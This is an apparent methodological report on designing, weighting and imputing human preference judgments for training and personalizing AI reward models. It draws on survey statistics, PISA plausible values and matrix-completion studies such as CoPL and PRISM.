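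Question order can affect answers even in a short task. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a Facebook survey with 53 questions in random order and found that answers to some questions shifted by up to about 0.3 standard deviations between the beginning and the end. Session length matters too, as the annotators in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* consistently reported that the quality of their work dropped significantly after two hours.

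Dropout is harder to fix. Only about 30 percent of the Facebook surveys were complete. Suppose the true share of raters who prefer response A is 60 percent on every prompt, but 20 percent of raters quit halfway, and they choose A 30 percent of the time while the rest choose it 67.5 percent of the time. If everyone sees the prompts in the same order, the measured share will be 60 percent for the early prompts and 67.5 percent for the late ones, as if the prompts differed. If the order is shuffled for each rater, it will be about 63 percent for every prompt. Shuffling therefore makes comparisons between prompts fair but leaves each estimate about 3 points too high.

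The developer can compare the early judgments of raters who quit with those of raters who finished to check whether their tastes differ. Giving the leftover prompts to replacement raters restores the number of judgments, but it may not restore the mix of tastes, because the replacements who finish may have tastes similar to those of the original raters who finished.

### Choosing the next prompt from earlier answers

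If a rater has picked the shorter answer eight times in a row, a ninth similar prompt will reveal little more about that person. Adaptive assignment uses earlier choices to decide what to ask next.

The method in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* describes each person and each question with a few numbers (four in the main results). It predicts an answer by multiplying the person's numbers by the question's and adding up the products:

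answer ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₄v₄

The question's numbers, v, come from earlier respondents' data. For a new person, the method picks the question that will leave the least total variance in u. Suppose there are only two traits, partisanship with a variance of 4 and environmental concern with a variance of 1, and the noise in an answer has a variance of 1. A question about partisanship alone cuts that trait's variance from 4 to 1 / (1/4 + 1) = 0.8. A question about the environment alone cuts the other trait's variance from 1 to 0.5, which is a smaller reduction, so the method picks the partisanship question first. A second partisanship question would then remove 0.36, less than the 0.5 from an environmental question, so the method picks the environmental question next.

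The basic version asks everyone the questions in the same order, because the variance doesn't depend on the answers. With a more realistic model of answers on a scale, the order depends on each person's earlier answers. In simulations with a 2016 US election survey, five questions chosen by the basic method predicted the remaining answers about as well as ten chosen at random.

Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with about 12,600 Facebook users, who saw 33 questions in the method's order, a random order or an expert's order. The method's order improved predictions faster for some questions, but the other two orders began to catch up after five questions. The method's order also lost more respondents. It put controversial questions early, and three of its first four were among the five that people skipped most. Preference collection could face the same trade-off, since prompts that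 reveal a lot about taste may also be unpleasant to judge.

*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both questions and respondents. In each round, a language model selects the question predicted to reduce uncertainty most. A second model, which links people through their demographics and answers, selects a varied set of respondents and predicts what everyone else would say. On a US election survey with 10 percent of people answering in each round, the system was 17.1 percent more accurate than the best alternative after one round and 12.6 percent more accurate after four. The alternatives also lacked its method of predicting missing answers, so the choice of people explains only part of the gain.

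In one comparison, raising the proportion of people who answered each round from 10 to 50 percent increased overall accuracy only from 48.8 to 50.7 percent. But accuracy rose from 35.6 to 54.5 percent for the tenth of people whose predictions benefited most from their real answers. A large gain is expected in this group because it was selected for improvement, but the result still shows that predictions can be good on average and poor for unusual people.

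### Choosing the rater for each comparison

The closest test on preference data comes from Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method selects a comparison and a rater together, aiming to reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters as much as possible. It assumes that everyone has the same underlying scores but that raters differ in reliability, β, which can vary by topic. For two responses whose scores differ by d, the information in a judgment is proportional to:

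β² × p × (1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

A more reliable rater gives more information when two responses have similar scores, but can give less when the scores are far apart. Suppose a rater with reliability β prefers the higher-scoring response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the score difference. One judgment then gives Fisher information β²p(1 − p) about d. At d = 0.5, this is 0.79 for a rater with β = 2 and 0.24 for one with β = 1. At d = 2, it is 0.071 for the rater with β = 2 and 0.105 for the one with β = 1, because the more reliable rater's answer is nearly certain in advance.

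The researchers tested the method on existing PRISM judgments, with raters sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. With a budget of 5,000 judgments, they trained a reward model and used it to pick one of two to four responses to each question. Humans had given the picked responses an average score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when the training comparisons and raters were chosen at random. With larger batches, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points. At both batch sizes, choosing the comparisons with the method but the raters at random did slightly worse than choosing both at random.

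These gains are small, and the assumption of shared scores makes the method risky for divided populations. As with the algorithm of Khetan and colleagues, a rater with a minority taste will look unreliable. The method will also rarely select that rater again, because information depends on β². It is better suited to collecting judgments from raters who apply a common standard than to measuring what the public prefers.

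Choosing questions adaptively makes more sense for learning what one user wants, since the answers don't have to represent anyone else. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) shows each new user the pair of responses its model is most uncertain about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses a person's earlier answers to decide which of their criteria to ask about next.

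### What adaptive assignment does to the missing data

Adaptive assignment can recreate the bias that random assignment prevents. In the population of brevity and detail lovers, suppose raters who choose the concise answer on an opening prompt have an 80 percent chance of getting a coding prompt next, while other raters have a 20 percent chance. Brevity lovers then judge more of the coding prompts, and the concise answer wins 70 percent of those judgments instead of 60 percent.

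Which judgments are missing now depends on an earlier answer, but the developer has recorded that answer, so the inverse-probability weighting described for Chatbot Arena works here too. Weights of 1.25 for people who chose the concise answer and 5 for the others bring the expected share back to 60 percent. Because the weights are unequal, 100 judgments give only about as much precision as 65 equally weighted ones. An analyst could instead fit a model to all the answers, including those on the opening prompt, but that works only if the model is right.

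Weighting fails if the rule for assigning prompts involves no randomness. If people who chose the long answer never got a coding prompt, there would be no coding judgments from them to weight. Very small probabilities are almost as bad. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that picked a random question 5 percent of the time. At the start of a 38-question survey, a question the method didn't favor would have about a 0.13 percent chance of being picked, and each answer to it would count about 760 times.

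Reserving part of the budget for random assignment is safer. In the 30-prompt example, each rater could judge two random prompts first, then eight chosen adaptively. The 600 random judgments would give an unbiased average over all 30 prompts, with a standard error of about 2 points. Alternatively, the developer can draw raters at random with known probabilities. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) uses such a rule, partly to share work fairly.

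To make either correction possible, the developer has to log the following for every assignment, including those the rater didn't complete:

- the rater, the prompt and the exact responses shown
- the batch or form, the prompt's position in the session and the order of the responses
- whether the rater answered, skipped or quit
- the version of the assignment rule and the earlier answers it used
- the probability that the rule would make this assignment

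Many datasets lack basic records. None of the datasets assessed in *Who and What?* includes batch identifiers, and analysts may not always be able to reconstruct them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends repeated judgments, crossed designs and information about each annotator, and describes the expected extra cost as modest. Even with good records, it can be hard to calculate valid uncertainty when collection is adaptive and raters differ, which Liu and colleagues call a largely open problem in their 2026 review.

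### Matching the scheme to the target

The table separates recommendations that researchers have tested on preference data from those that rest on analogy with tests, surveys or general sampling theory. Even the studies on preference data mostly used simulated raters or existing judgments.

| Target | Suitable scheme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share on one prompt | Random assignment, stratified by known groups | Analogy: survey sampling |
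| Average over prompts | Random assignment with mixed topics and many raters | Analogy: sampling theory and surveys |
| Average utility | Random assignment, with each rater repeating comparisons | Preference data: simulations based on Chatbot Arena votes tested the repeats, not the assignment |
| Spread between people and types of rater | Random assignment or all block pairs from a small pool, with divisive anchors | Analogy: educational tests and surveys |
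| One person's preferences | Adaptive choice of response pairs | Preference data: PRISM |
| Reward model for a divided population | Mixed topics, with at least some random assignment | Preference data: HH with synthetic labels |
| Reward model for one shared standard | Adaptive choice of comparison and rater | Preference data: existing PRISM judgments, with small gains |

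## How should judgments that were never collected be imputed?

Imputation means filling empty cells with predicted answers. An analyst who wants to describe a population should fill each gap several times with random draws from a model, then use the differences between the fills to estimate the uncertainty. Filling each gap once with the best guess gives misleading results, even if the model is correct.

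### What best guesses do to the data

Suppose 200 raters judge prompt 1, and a random half of them also judge prompt 2:

| Choice on prompt 1 | Chose A on prompt 2 | Chose B on prompt 2 | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 raters) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B (100 raters) | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Of the raters who judged prompt 2, 80 percent of those in the first row and 60 percent of those in the second chose A, so A is the most likely answer for every missing judgment. Instead of filling every gap with A, an analyst could use the predicted chance of A for that row, 0.8 or 0.6, or draw each missing answer at random using that chance.

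| | Share choosing A on prompt 2 | Standard deviation of answers | Correlation with prompt 1 | Calculated standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 collected judgments | 70% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 4.6 points |
| Filled with the most likely answer | 85% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 2.5 points |
| Filled with the predicted chance | 70% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 2.3 points |
| Filled with one random draw each (on average) | 70% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 3.2 points |

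The first method records all 100 people who weren't asked as choosing A, although about 30 of them would have chosen B. Using the predicted chances gives the right share but leaves out the variation between people who made the same choice on prompt 1, so the two prompts look more closely related than they are. Random draws restore that variation, but the standard error is still too small because the calculation treats 100 imputed answers as real ones.

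### Multiple imputation

Donald Rubin's remedy is to fill the table several times and see how much the results differ:

1. Fit a model that predicts the missing answers from the recorded data. Here it consists of the two chances, 0.8 and 0.6.
2. Draw new values for the chances from the range that the data support, such as 0.83 and 0.56.
3. Draw every missing answer at random using the new chances.
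4. Calculate the result of interest and its variance from the completed table, as if all the answers were real.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are m completed tables, then average the m results.

Rubin's rule gives the variance of that average:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average of the variances from step 4. B is the variance of the m results around their mean, with m − 1 in the denominator. The extra B/m term accounts for m being finite.

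Suppose five completed tables give shares of 72, 66, 70, 74 and 68 percent, with a mean of 70. In squared percentage points, W is about 10.5 and B is (4 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 4)/4 = 10. T is therefore 10.5 + 1.2 × 10 = 22.5, and more than half of it comes from the missing answers. The standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.2 if only W were counted.

Step 2 is easy to leave out. If the analyst used exactly 0.8 and 0.6 in every table, B would be only about half as large, because the fills would not reflect the uncertainty from estimating each chance from 50 people.

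### Plausible values

Analysts can also treat a person's ability or taste as missing data, though it is missing for everyone. Plausible values are random draws of this unobserved quantity. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, by von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, shows with a basketball example why testing agencies use them.

Players' long-run free-throw rates average 50 percent at School A and 70 percent at School B, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each school. Each player takes ten free throws at a tryout, and we want to describe the two groups.

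A player's tryout result is a noisy measure of their long-run rate. Its error variance is about 250 squared points, while the variance in true rates between players is 100. The best guess of a player's rate is therefore only 100/(100 + 250), or 29 percent, of the way from the school's average to the player's result. For a player who makes six of ten shots, the best guess is 52.9 percent at School A and 67.1 percent at School B. In a simulated tryout with 20 players from each school, the players who made six shots had true rates averaging 52.4 and 66.5 percent, close to these guesses.

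They were still bad for describing the spread. Among the 20 players from School A, the standard deviations were:

| True rates | Tryout results | Best guesses | First set of plausible values | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

The tryout results vary more than the players' true rates because they contain luck as well as skill. The best guesses vary less than the true rates because everyone who made six shots gets the same number. In theory, the best guesses have a variance of about 29, and the true rates of players with the same guess have a variance of about 71. A plausible value adds a random draw with a variance of 71 to the best guess, which brings the total variance back to 100.

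### Latent regression

PISA uses a larger version of this method, described in the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023). (The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the test.) The method has two parts. A measurement model gives the chance of each answer for a student of a given ability, using the logistic formula for test items. A population model predicts ability from the student's background, much as the school predicted a player's shooting. Statisticians call this second part a latent regression, because it is a regression whose outcome nobody observes. Bayes' rule combines the two:

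P(ability given answers and background) ∝ P(answers given ability) × P(ability given background)

The result is the student's posterior distribution, the range of abilities consistent with everything recorded about that student. The PISA team first condenses the background questions into fewer summary variables. For each country, it then estimates the regression, draws a new set of regression coefficients, recalculates each student's posterior and draws an ability from it. It makes these draws ten times. Analysts calculate a result with each of the ten sets and combine the results with Rubin's rule.

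von Davier and colleagues compared plausible values with scores for individual students in simulated data. They used the set-up in which the gap between students of high and low socioeconomic status shrank as the test got shorter. The table gives their results for the eight-item test.

| | Gap between groups | Standard deviation, high group | Standard deviation, low group | 90th percentile, low group |
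|---|---|---|---|---|
| True abilities | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Maximum likelihood score | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Best guess from answers | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Best guess from answers and group | 1.37 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Plausible values | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Including the group in the best guess almost restores the gap, but it makes each group look too uniform. Only the plausible values come close on every measure. The last column matters when reporting how many students in a group pass a threshold.

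Averaging each student's five plausible values before the analysis leaves the group means unchanged but makes the standard deviations within the groups too low (0.56 and 0.57), because it removes most of the random part. A single plausible value is a poor score for an individual, since part of it is deliberate noise, so a developer shouldn't use one to personalize a model for a user.

The simulation favors plausible values, because the answers came from the same kind of model that the analysis assumed.

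### From abilities to tastes

Nobody appears to have published plausible values for judgments of AI responses, but the method carries over if we add a taste to the Bradley–Terry formula. For rater i and prompt j:

log-odds of choosing A = d(j) + θ(i) × x(j)

Here x(j) is a known difference between the responses, such as how much more concise A is. θ(i) is how much the rater cares about that difference, and d(j) is the score difference for someone who doesn't care about it at all. If θ were the same for everyone, this would be an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The population model then predicts θ from the rater's background:

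θ(i) = prediction from background + individual variation

The population of brevity and detail lovers is a simple case. If A is the concise answer on every prompt, we can set d to 0 and x to 1. Then θ is 2.20 for brevity lovers, who choose A 90 percent of the time, and −0.85 for detail lovers, who choose it 30 percent of the time. We can also suppose that half the raters are programmers, and that 70 percent of programmers and 30 percent of the other raters love brevity.

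Now take a programmer who makes three judgments and chooses the concise answer twice. The odds that this person loves brevity are:

(0.7 × 0.9² × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.3² × 0.7) = 3

The programmer has a 75 percent chance of being in the brevity group, while someone in another job who makes the same choices has a 36 percent chance. To draw plausible values, the analyst uses the programmer's 75 percent chance to assign group membership independently in each completed dataset. The table shows the average share of brevity lovers that each method would find if every rater made three judgments.

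| | Programmers | Others | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Most likely group, from judgments | 75% | 44% | 30 points |
| Most likely group, from judgments and occupation | 75% | 24% | 51 points |
| Random draws, from judgments | 64% | 36% | 27 points |
| Random draws, from judgments and occupation | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

After drawing a rater's taste, an analyst can use the formula to calculate the rater's chance of choosing A on any prompt, then fill the cell with a second random draw. Repeating this produces several complete rater-by-prompt matrices. Low-rank and neural models can also predict the empty cells, but their predictions need the same random draws before the analyst uses them to describe a population.

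The example assumes the groups' tastes are known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from raters who each judged several related prompts, and draw new estimates for each completed matrix.

### What has to be true

The analyst needs to know why each rater judged some prompts and not others. Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, treat the items a student never received as missing data. With an appropriate model, the analysis is valid even if a computer chooses items based on a student's earlier answers. PISA 2022 used adaptive mathematics tests but still gave a random quarter of students a non-adaptive version. If raters skip prompts for unrecorded reasons, imputation gives them the preferences of people who answered and who look similar in the data.

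Some raters must also have judged both kinds of prompts that the analyst wants to relate. If coding and medical prompts go to different raters, an imputation model will still produce a complete table with a correlation between the two topics, but that correlation comes from the model's assumptions. The variance calculated with Rubin's rule doesn't reflect this problem, because every imputed table uses the same assumptions.

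Imputation may not recover how two questions relate when too few people answered both. Rässler, Koller and Mäenpää (2002), in *A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German Media and Consumer Surveys*, took completed market research interviews and deleted answers as if each person had received a common core and two of four other modules. Only a sixth of people then had answers to both questions in a pair from different non-core modules. The researchers filled each gap with the real answer of a person whose predicted answer was similar, a technique called predictive mean matching. In the media survey, this reproduced the distributions of single questions and their relations with core questions well in the larger samples. But relations between two non-core questions differed significantly from the original far more often than the 5 percent expected by chance. The researchers suggest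 several causes, including the small overlap and their use of a linear model for answers that weren't on a linear scale.

Imputation can't recover average utility from one comparison per rater, because two populations with different average utilities can produce identical data, and any imputation method will fill in both datasets the same way.

### Matching the imputation to later analyses

The imputation model must also include every relationship that someone will later study. In the programmer example, draws that ignored occupation gave a gap of 27 points instead of 40. Without occupation, the model pulls everyone toward the same overall average, so part of each draw is unrelated to the rater's job. An analyst who received only the draws could not detect this error.

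Xiao-Li Meng named this requirement congeniality in 1994. The person who fills the gaps often has little contact with the people who use the data, so they may use different models. The usual advice is to include as many variables as possible in the imputation model, but the model's form matters too. *Plausible values*, an article on the limitations of the method in PISA, notes that PISA's draws assume a "flat" linear regression, whereas many researchers want to separate differences between schools from differences within them. Similarly, for preference data, testing whether programmers' tastes differ from other people's by the same amount in India and Brazil requires a population model that lets the difference vary by country.

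An omission matters less when each rater makes more judgments, because the judgments reveal the rater's taste. In the example, leaving out occupation would give a gap of 15 points with one judgment per rater, 27 with three and 38 with ten. Omissions therefore affect results more in preference datasets with few judgments per rater than in a two-hour test.

### The dispute over PISA's background questions

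PISA's designers faced this problem when they tried to ask more background questions without taking more of each student's time. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Context Questionnaire Framework* describes how the 2012 round split 41 minutes of student questions across three forms, with each student spending 30 minutes on one form. The designers rotated whole topics between forms, so no student answered questions on every topic. This left out a large share of the background answers that the population model uses to draw plausible values.

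According to the OECD, many researchers found that the rotation had very small or negligible effects on the measurement model and the plausible values. Von Davier (2014) took the critical side in *Imputing Proficiency Data under Planned Missingness in Population Models*. The OECD summarizes the concerns as possible bias in the plausible values and smaller samples in regressions with several background variables. No student would have complete data for a regression that used topics from all three rotated parts.

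Kaplan and Su (2018), in *On imputation for planned missing data in context questionnaires using plausible values*, tested designs of this kind by deleting answers from the PISA 2006 data for 5,611 American students. Fifteen background variables stayed complete, and the researchers rotated the other 19 in three ways:

| Design | Missing answers on rotated variables | Pairs of rotated variables seen together | Coefficients with small bias |
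|---|---|---|---|
| Two forms | 50% | Only within the same form | 90% |
| 19 forms | 50% | All, on three to five forms each | 100% |
| Three forms, as in PISA 2012 | 33% | All | 100% |

The last column covers multiple imputation of the background answers. It gives the percentage of coefficients, in a regression of science scores on background variables, that were within 0.08 standard deviations of the results from the full data. The average science score hardly changed, from 489.0 with the full data to between 489.1 and 489.3 with the other designs. Correlations between background variables lost the most accuracy with two forms and the least with three.

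These results partly support both sides. The national average stayed accurate, as the defenders said, but the accuracy of the estimated relations between variables depended on the design. The three-form design did best partly because it deleted less data. Comparing the two-form and 19-form designs is fairer because both deleted half the answers, and it shows the value of having every pair of variables appear together. In separate simulations, Su found that bias depends on the amount of overlap, the percentage of missing answers and the distributions of the variables.

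Kaplan and Su also faced a circular problem, because drawing plausible values requires background answers, and filling in missing background answers requires plausible values. In a 2016 study, they left plausible values out when filling in the background answers and found biased correlations between the two. In 2018, they drew initial plausible values from the test answers alone, used them to fill in the background answers, and then drew the final plausible values using the completed background answers. They filled in the background answers five times and drew five sets of plausible values each time, giving 25 sets. Combining results across these sets requires a modified version of Rubin's rule, because draws that share the same completed background answers aren't independent.

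PISA went back to a single form in 2015 and 2018 and lengthened the questionnaire to 35 minutes. For 2022 it chose a different kind of rotation, in which every student gets questions on every topic but only some of the questions on each. A preference collection could copy this by giving each rater a few prompts about each taste being measured, such as length, formality and bluntness, and varying the prompts between raters.

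### When to impute and when to estimate directly

Imputation adds no information to a model that can use incomplete data. Jewsbury and colleagues' likelihood for a test in which students receive different items includes only the items each student received. An analyst can fit the taste model to the collected judgments in the same way. In the 200-rater example, the direct estimate is the average of 80 and 60 percent, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Multiple imputation approaches the same answer as the number of fills grows, and with five fills its standard error was 4.7 points. Ignoring the people who weren't asked gives a standard error of 4.6 points.

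The small improvement from 4.6 to 4.5 comes from using prompt 1 to predict prompt 2. If n people judge prompt 2, N people judge prompt 1, and the two judgments have a correlation of ρ, the prediction makes the data on prompt 2 worth approximately:

1 / ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N) judgments

With n = 100 and N = 200, this is 102 judgments at the example's correlation of 0.22, 108 at 0.375 and 168 at 0.9. Judgments of two different prompts rarely have a correlation as high as 0.9, although several prompts together would predict better than one. Survey designers can improve prediction by choosing which questions to put on each form. *An Evaluation of Matrix Sampling Methods* built forms for a US health survey so that the questions on each form help to predict those left off it.

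Imputation is most useful when one team collects the data and many others analyze them. Few outside researchers can fit PISA's full model, but they can easily calculate an average for each of its ten draws per student. A developer could similarly release a preference dataset with ten draws of each rater's tastes, generated using background details too sensitive to publish. The release should include the original judgments and list the variables in the population model, so that researchers studying other variables can fit their own model.

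Imputed judgments are a poor way to enlarge a reward model's training set. If the imputation model uses the same response features as the reward model, the imputed judgments only repeat information in the collected ones, but the training loss counts them as independent evidence. If the imputation model also uses raters' backgrounds, it can correct for an uneven assignment of raters to prompts. In the coding example, imputing the missing judgments separately for brevity and detail lovers would bring the share preferring concise answers from 84 percent back to 60. But averaging the two groups' shares gives the same 60 percent without imputation.

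## Can a model that learns about raters make up for few judgments from each?

A model that learns about raters can make up for having few judgments from each one if many people share a few patterns of taste and judge overlapping sets of prompts. It can then use similar people's answers to predict the answers a person never gave. The method works well on simulated raters, but on difficult pairs of AI responses it has predicted real people's choices only a little better than chance.

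### Filling a table with short vectors

Low-rank matrix completion gives each rater and each prompt a short list of numbers, called a vector, and multiplies the rater's vector by the prompt's to predict a judgment. In the simplest case, each vector has a single number, u for the rater and v for the prompt, and u × v is the log-odds that the rater chooses response A. The table shows three raters, with two cells missing.

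| | Prompt 1 (v = 2) | Prompt 2 (v = 1) | Prompt 3 (v = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (u = 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Rater 2 (u = −0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | ? |
| Rater 3 (u = 0.5) | 1 | ? | −1 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the filled cells determine the missing ones. Rater 2's log-odds are −0.5 times Rater 1's, so on prompt 3 they are 1, or a 73 percent chance of choosing A. Rater 3's log-odds on prompt 2 are 0.5, or a 62 percent chance. The pattern might reflect a liking for short answers, with v as the amount by which A is shorter, but nobody has to measure length or know that it matters.

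If tastes vary in several ways, each rater and each prompt gets several numbers, and each cell in the table is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Zhang and colleagues used a model of this kind to choose survey questions. The table's rank is the number of separate patterns in it. With 10,000 raters, 1,000 prompts and a rank of 3, 33,000 numbers describe 10 million cells, and 16 judgments per rater would supply 160,000 observations.

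Real data contain choices or ratings instead of exact log-odds, so an analyst looks for the vectors that fit them best. For ratings, Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, minimize:

sum over collected ratings of (rating − u·v)² + γ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in u and v)

Here u·v is the sum of the products. The second term pulls predictions toward zero, which keeps the model from fitting noise when a rater has given few answers.

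### What recovery requires

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that completion can recover each person's score for each item if people compare randomly drawn pairs and everyone has a roughly similar chance of judging any pair. The table of choice probabilities must also be close to low rank, with its patterns spread over many people and items. If only one rater holds a strong opinion about a prompt, that opinion can't be inferred from other cells in the table.

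Under these conditions, how many judgments each person must make depends mainly on the number of patterns and how evenly they are spread. It hardly depends on the number of items, whereas learning each person's scores separately requires comparisons at least in proportion to that number. This result assumes that the number of people grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 responses would require on the order of 10,000 people.

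When batches share no raters or prompts, the model cannot recover how raters in one batch would judge prompts in the other. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 judge only prompts 1 and 2, and Raters 3 and 4 judge only prompts 3 and 4. Reversing the sign of every rater's and prompt's number in the second batch leaves every product within that batch unchanged, but it switches every prediction for a rater from one batch on a prompt from the other between A and B. Completion also fails with one judgment per rater, because no one has judged two prompts.

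### CoPL and its simulated raters

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. In its main test, 10,000 simulated users each judge 8 or 16 of 25,993 response pairs. With eight judgments each, two users have only about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a pair, so comparing users directly would hardly work.

CoPL instead links users indirectly. It builds a network that connects each user to the responses they preferred and, with a different kind of link, to those they rejected. Each user and response starts with a random vector, which is repeatedly updated using the vectors of its neighbors. If users 1 and 2 liked the same response, and users 2 and 3 liked another, user 3's choices can affect user 1's vector. Training adjusts the network so that the products of vectors match the recorded choices. The user's vector then adjusts how a language model reads and scores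 responses for that user.

The table shows percent accuracy on new pairs with a small language model (Gemma-2b). In one setting, half the users prioritize helpfulness and half prioritize honesty. The other setting adds groups that prioritize instruction following and truthfulness. I2E, VPL and PAL are earlier methods that also learn about individual users.

| | Two groups, 8 judgments each | Four groups, 16 judgments each |
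|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| I2E | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| VPL | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| PAL | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| CoPL | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Separate model per known group, trained on all pairs | 64.5 | 61.5 |

With two groups, ignoring the users altogether lowers average accuracy by only two points, but the single model fails on pairs where the groups disagree. It is right on 49.9 percent of those pairs, because any fixed answer is wrong for half of the users, compared with 74.5 percent of pairs where both groups prefer the same response. VPL does no better when the groups disagree, at 50.3 percent, so it has learned almost nothing about which users prefer which response. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL nearly matches the separate group models on these pairs.

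CoPL also has to predict judgments of responses that nobody has seen. The vectors alone correctly predict 84 to 90 percent of unrecorded choices between responses already in the network. On new pairs, where CoPL uses the language model, accuracy falls to between 62 and 64 percent. A model given each user's group does about equally well, so most of the loss probably comes from judging new text rather than from modeling the users poorly. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small to capture subtle differences between responses.

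Filling in every missing judgment and training the reward model on the result lowered its accuracy slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8 percent with two groups and from 62.6 to 62.3 percent with four. The extra labels contained the errors of the model that produced them.

### Tests on real raters

Real people are harder to predict than these simulated users, who all answer exactly like the rest of their group. There seems to be no published test of CoPL on real raters, but two of its competitors, VPL and PAL, have been tested on them. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 723 people in PRISM, with a median of 22 preference pairs each, and tested several methods on 378 of them. VPL predicted 58 percent of these people's choices, and PAL predicted 54 to 57 percent, depending on the language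 model. A language model with no information about the person predicted 52 to 54 percent.

Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only prompts that an AI model classified as open to personal taste and pairs on which five AI judges tended to disagree. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons would probably be higher, but much of it would come from predicting preferences that most people share.

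Few datasets allow such tests. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that identifies its users, records their stated preferences and includes their ratings of several responses to each prompt. Chatbot Arena normally collects anonymous votes, but Ryan and colleagues used a release of 33,000 conversations that distinguishes its 13,383 users. Only 131 of those users passed their filters.

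Training a separate model for each person doesn't solve the problem either. *EXACT* (2026) fitted a reward model to each of ten people, who had each made 20 to 100 comparisons of summaries, and the models were right 54 to 61 percent of the time.

In the most direct test, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One had learned a vector for each person from that person's old ratings. Another had trained on everyone's pooled ratings, without information about who gave them. Participants preferred the personalized model to a generic model and to one given a description of the user in its prompt, but the personalized model had only a marginal advantage over the one trained on pooled ratings.

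This doesn't show that people have nearly the same tastes. Their tastes may have changed over the two years, and the original responses were supposed to stay under 50 words, which left little room to learn how much detail each person likes. Kirk and colleagues also note that different people ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn some personal preferences through the prompts. The same link between taste and topic biases estimates for the whole population, but it can help a chatbot serve the people who usually ask those questions.

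### Few answers about a small, fixed set

Completion can work with real people when everyone judges items from the same small pool. Sengupta and colleagues asked people how funny 100 short animal animations were, recruiting about 50 people for each version of the survey. From each person's 80 answers, they repeatedly drew a small random subset, completed the table, and tried to predict 20 direct comparisons by the same person. They ran similar surveys on whether streets looked safe and whether paintings were likable.

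With eight ratings per person on a continuous scale, 68 percent of the predictions for the animations were right. Accuracy rose to 75 percent with 16 ratings and 85 percent with all 80. Even in the sparsest case, 8 percent of the cells were filled and each animation had about four ratings. In CoPL, the simulated users filled at most 0.06 percent of the cells.

The best question format depended on whether the goal was to predict individuals' preferences or the group's overall ranking. Pairwise comparisons predicted individuals' preferences about as well as five-point ratings did, but they were the worst of the four formats for predicting the group's ranking. Yes-or-no ratings were the worst for individuals but among the best for the group. A format that works well for personalization therefore may not give the best estimate of what the public prefers.

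### Small groups and unusual tastes

Completion tends to lose patterns that few people share. Suppose 950 raters differ only in whether they like brevity, which matters on ten prompts, and 50 others differ only in whether they like bluntness, which matters on ten other prompts. Each rater's log-odds of choosing response A are 1 or −1 on the ten prompts where their preference matters and 0 on the rest. The best rank-1 model captures 95 percent of the squared variation in this table, but for the 50 raters who differ on bluntness, it predicts a 50 percent chance of choosing A on every prompt.

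Allowing a second pattern would fix this if the data were complete and free of noise. With sparse data, analysts usually add a penalty. Fan and colleagues use a common one, the nuclear norm, which subtracts the same amount from the strength of every pattern. A pattern's strength grows with the square root of the number of people who share it. Here the strengths are 97.5 for brevity and 22.4 for bluntness, so a penalty of 20 would shrink the brevity pattern by a fifth and the bluntness pattern by nine tenths. Recruiting more people who care about bluntness would strengthen that pattern. CoPL's tests don't show how serious the uneven shrinkage is, because its simulated groups were all the same size.

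New raters with unusual tastes are also difficult to model. CoPL gives a new rater a weighted average of the vectors of existing raters who liked some of the same responses, with more weight on those whose predicted choices match the new rater's answers. This predicted better than a plain average (61.6 percent against 59.9, with four groups). But an average always lies among the vectors that went into it, so if nobody else in the network likes blunt answers, a new rater who does will get the vector of someone with more common tastes, however consistently they answer.

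A prompt that nobody has judged also has no vector, so the model must infer one from the prompt's text or from another source, such as an AI model's rating.

### Predicting a distribution for each missing score

*Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the probability of each possible score rather than a single best guess, so its predictions can show how uncertain the model is about a rater or prompt with little data. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It represents each score by the item, the judge and the criterion, such as naturalness or conciseness. During training, 15 percent of the collected scores are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

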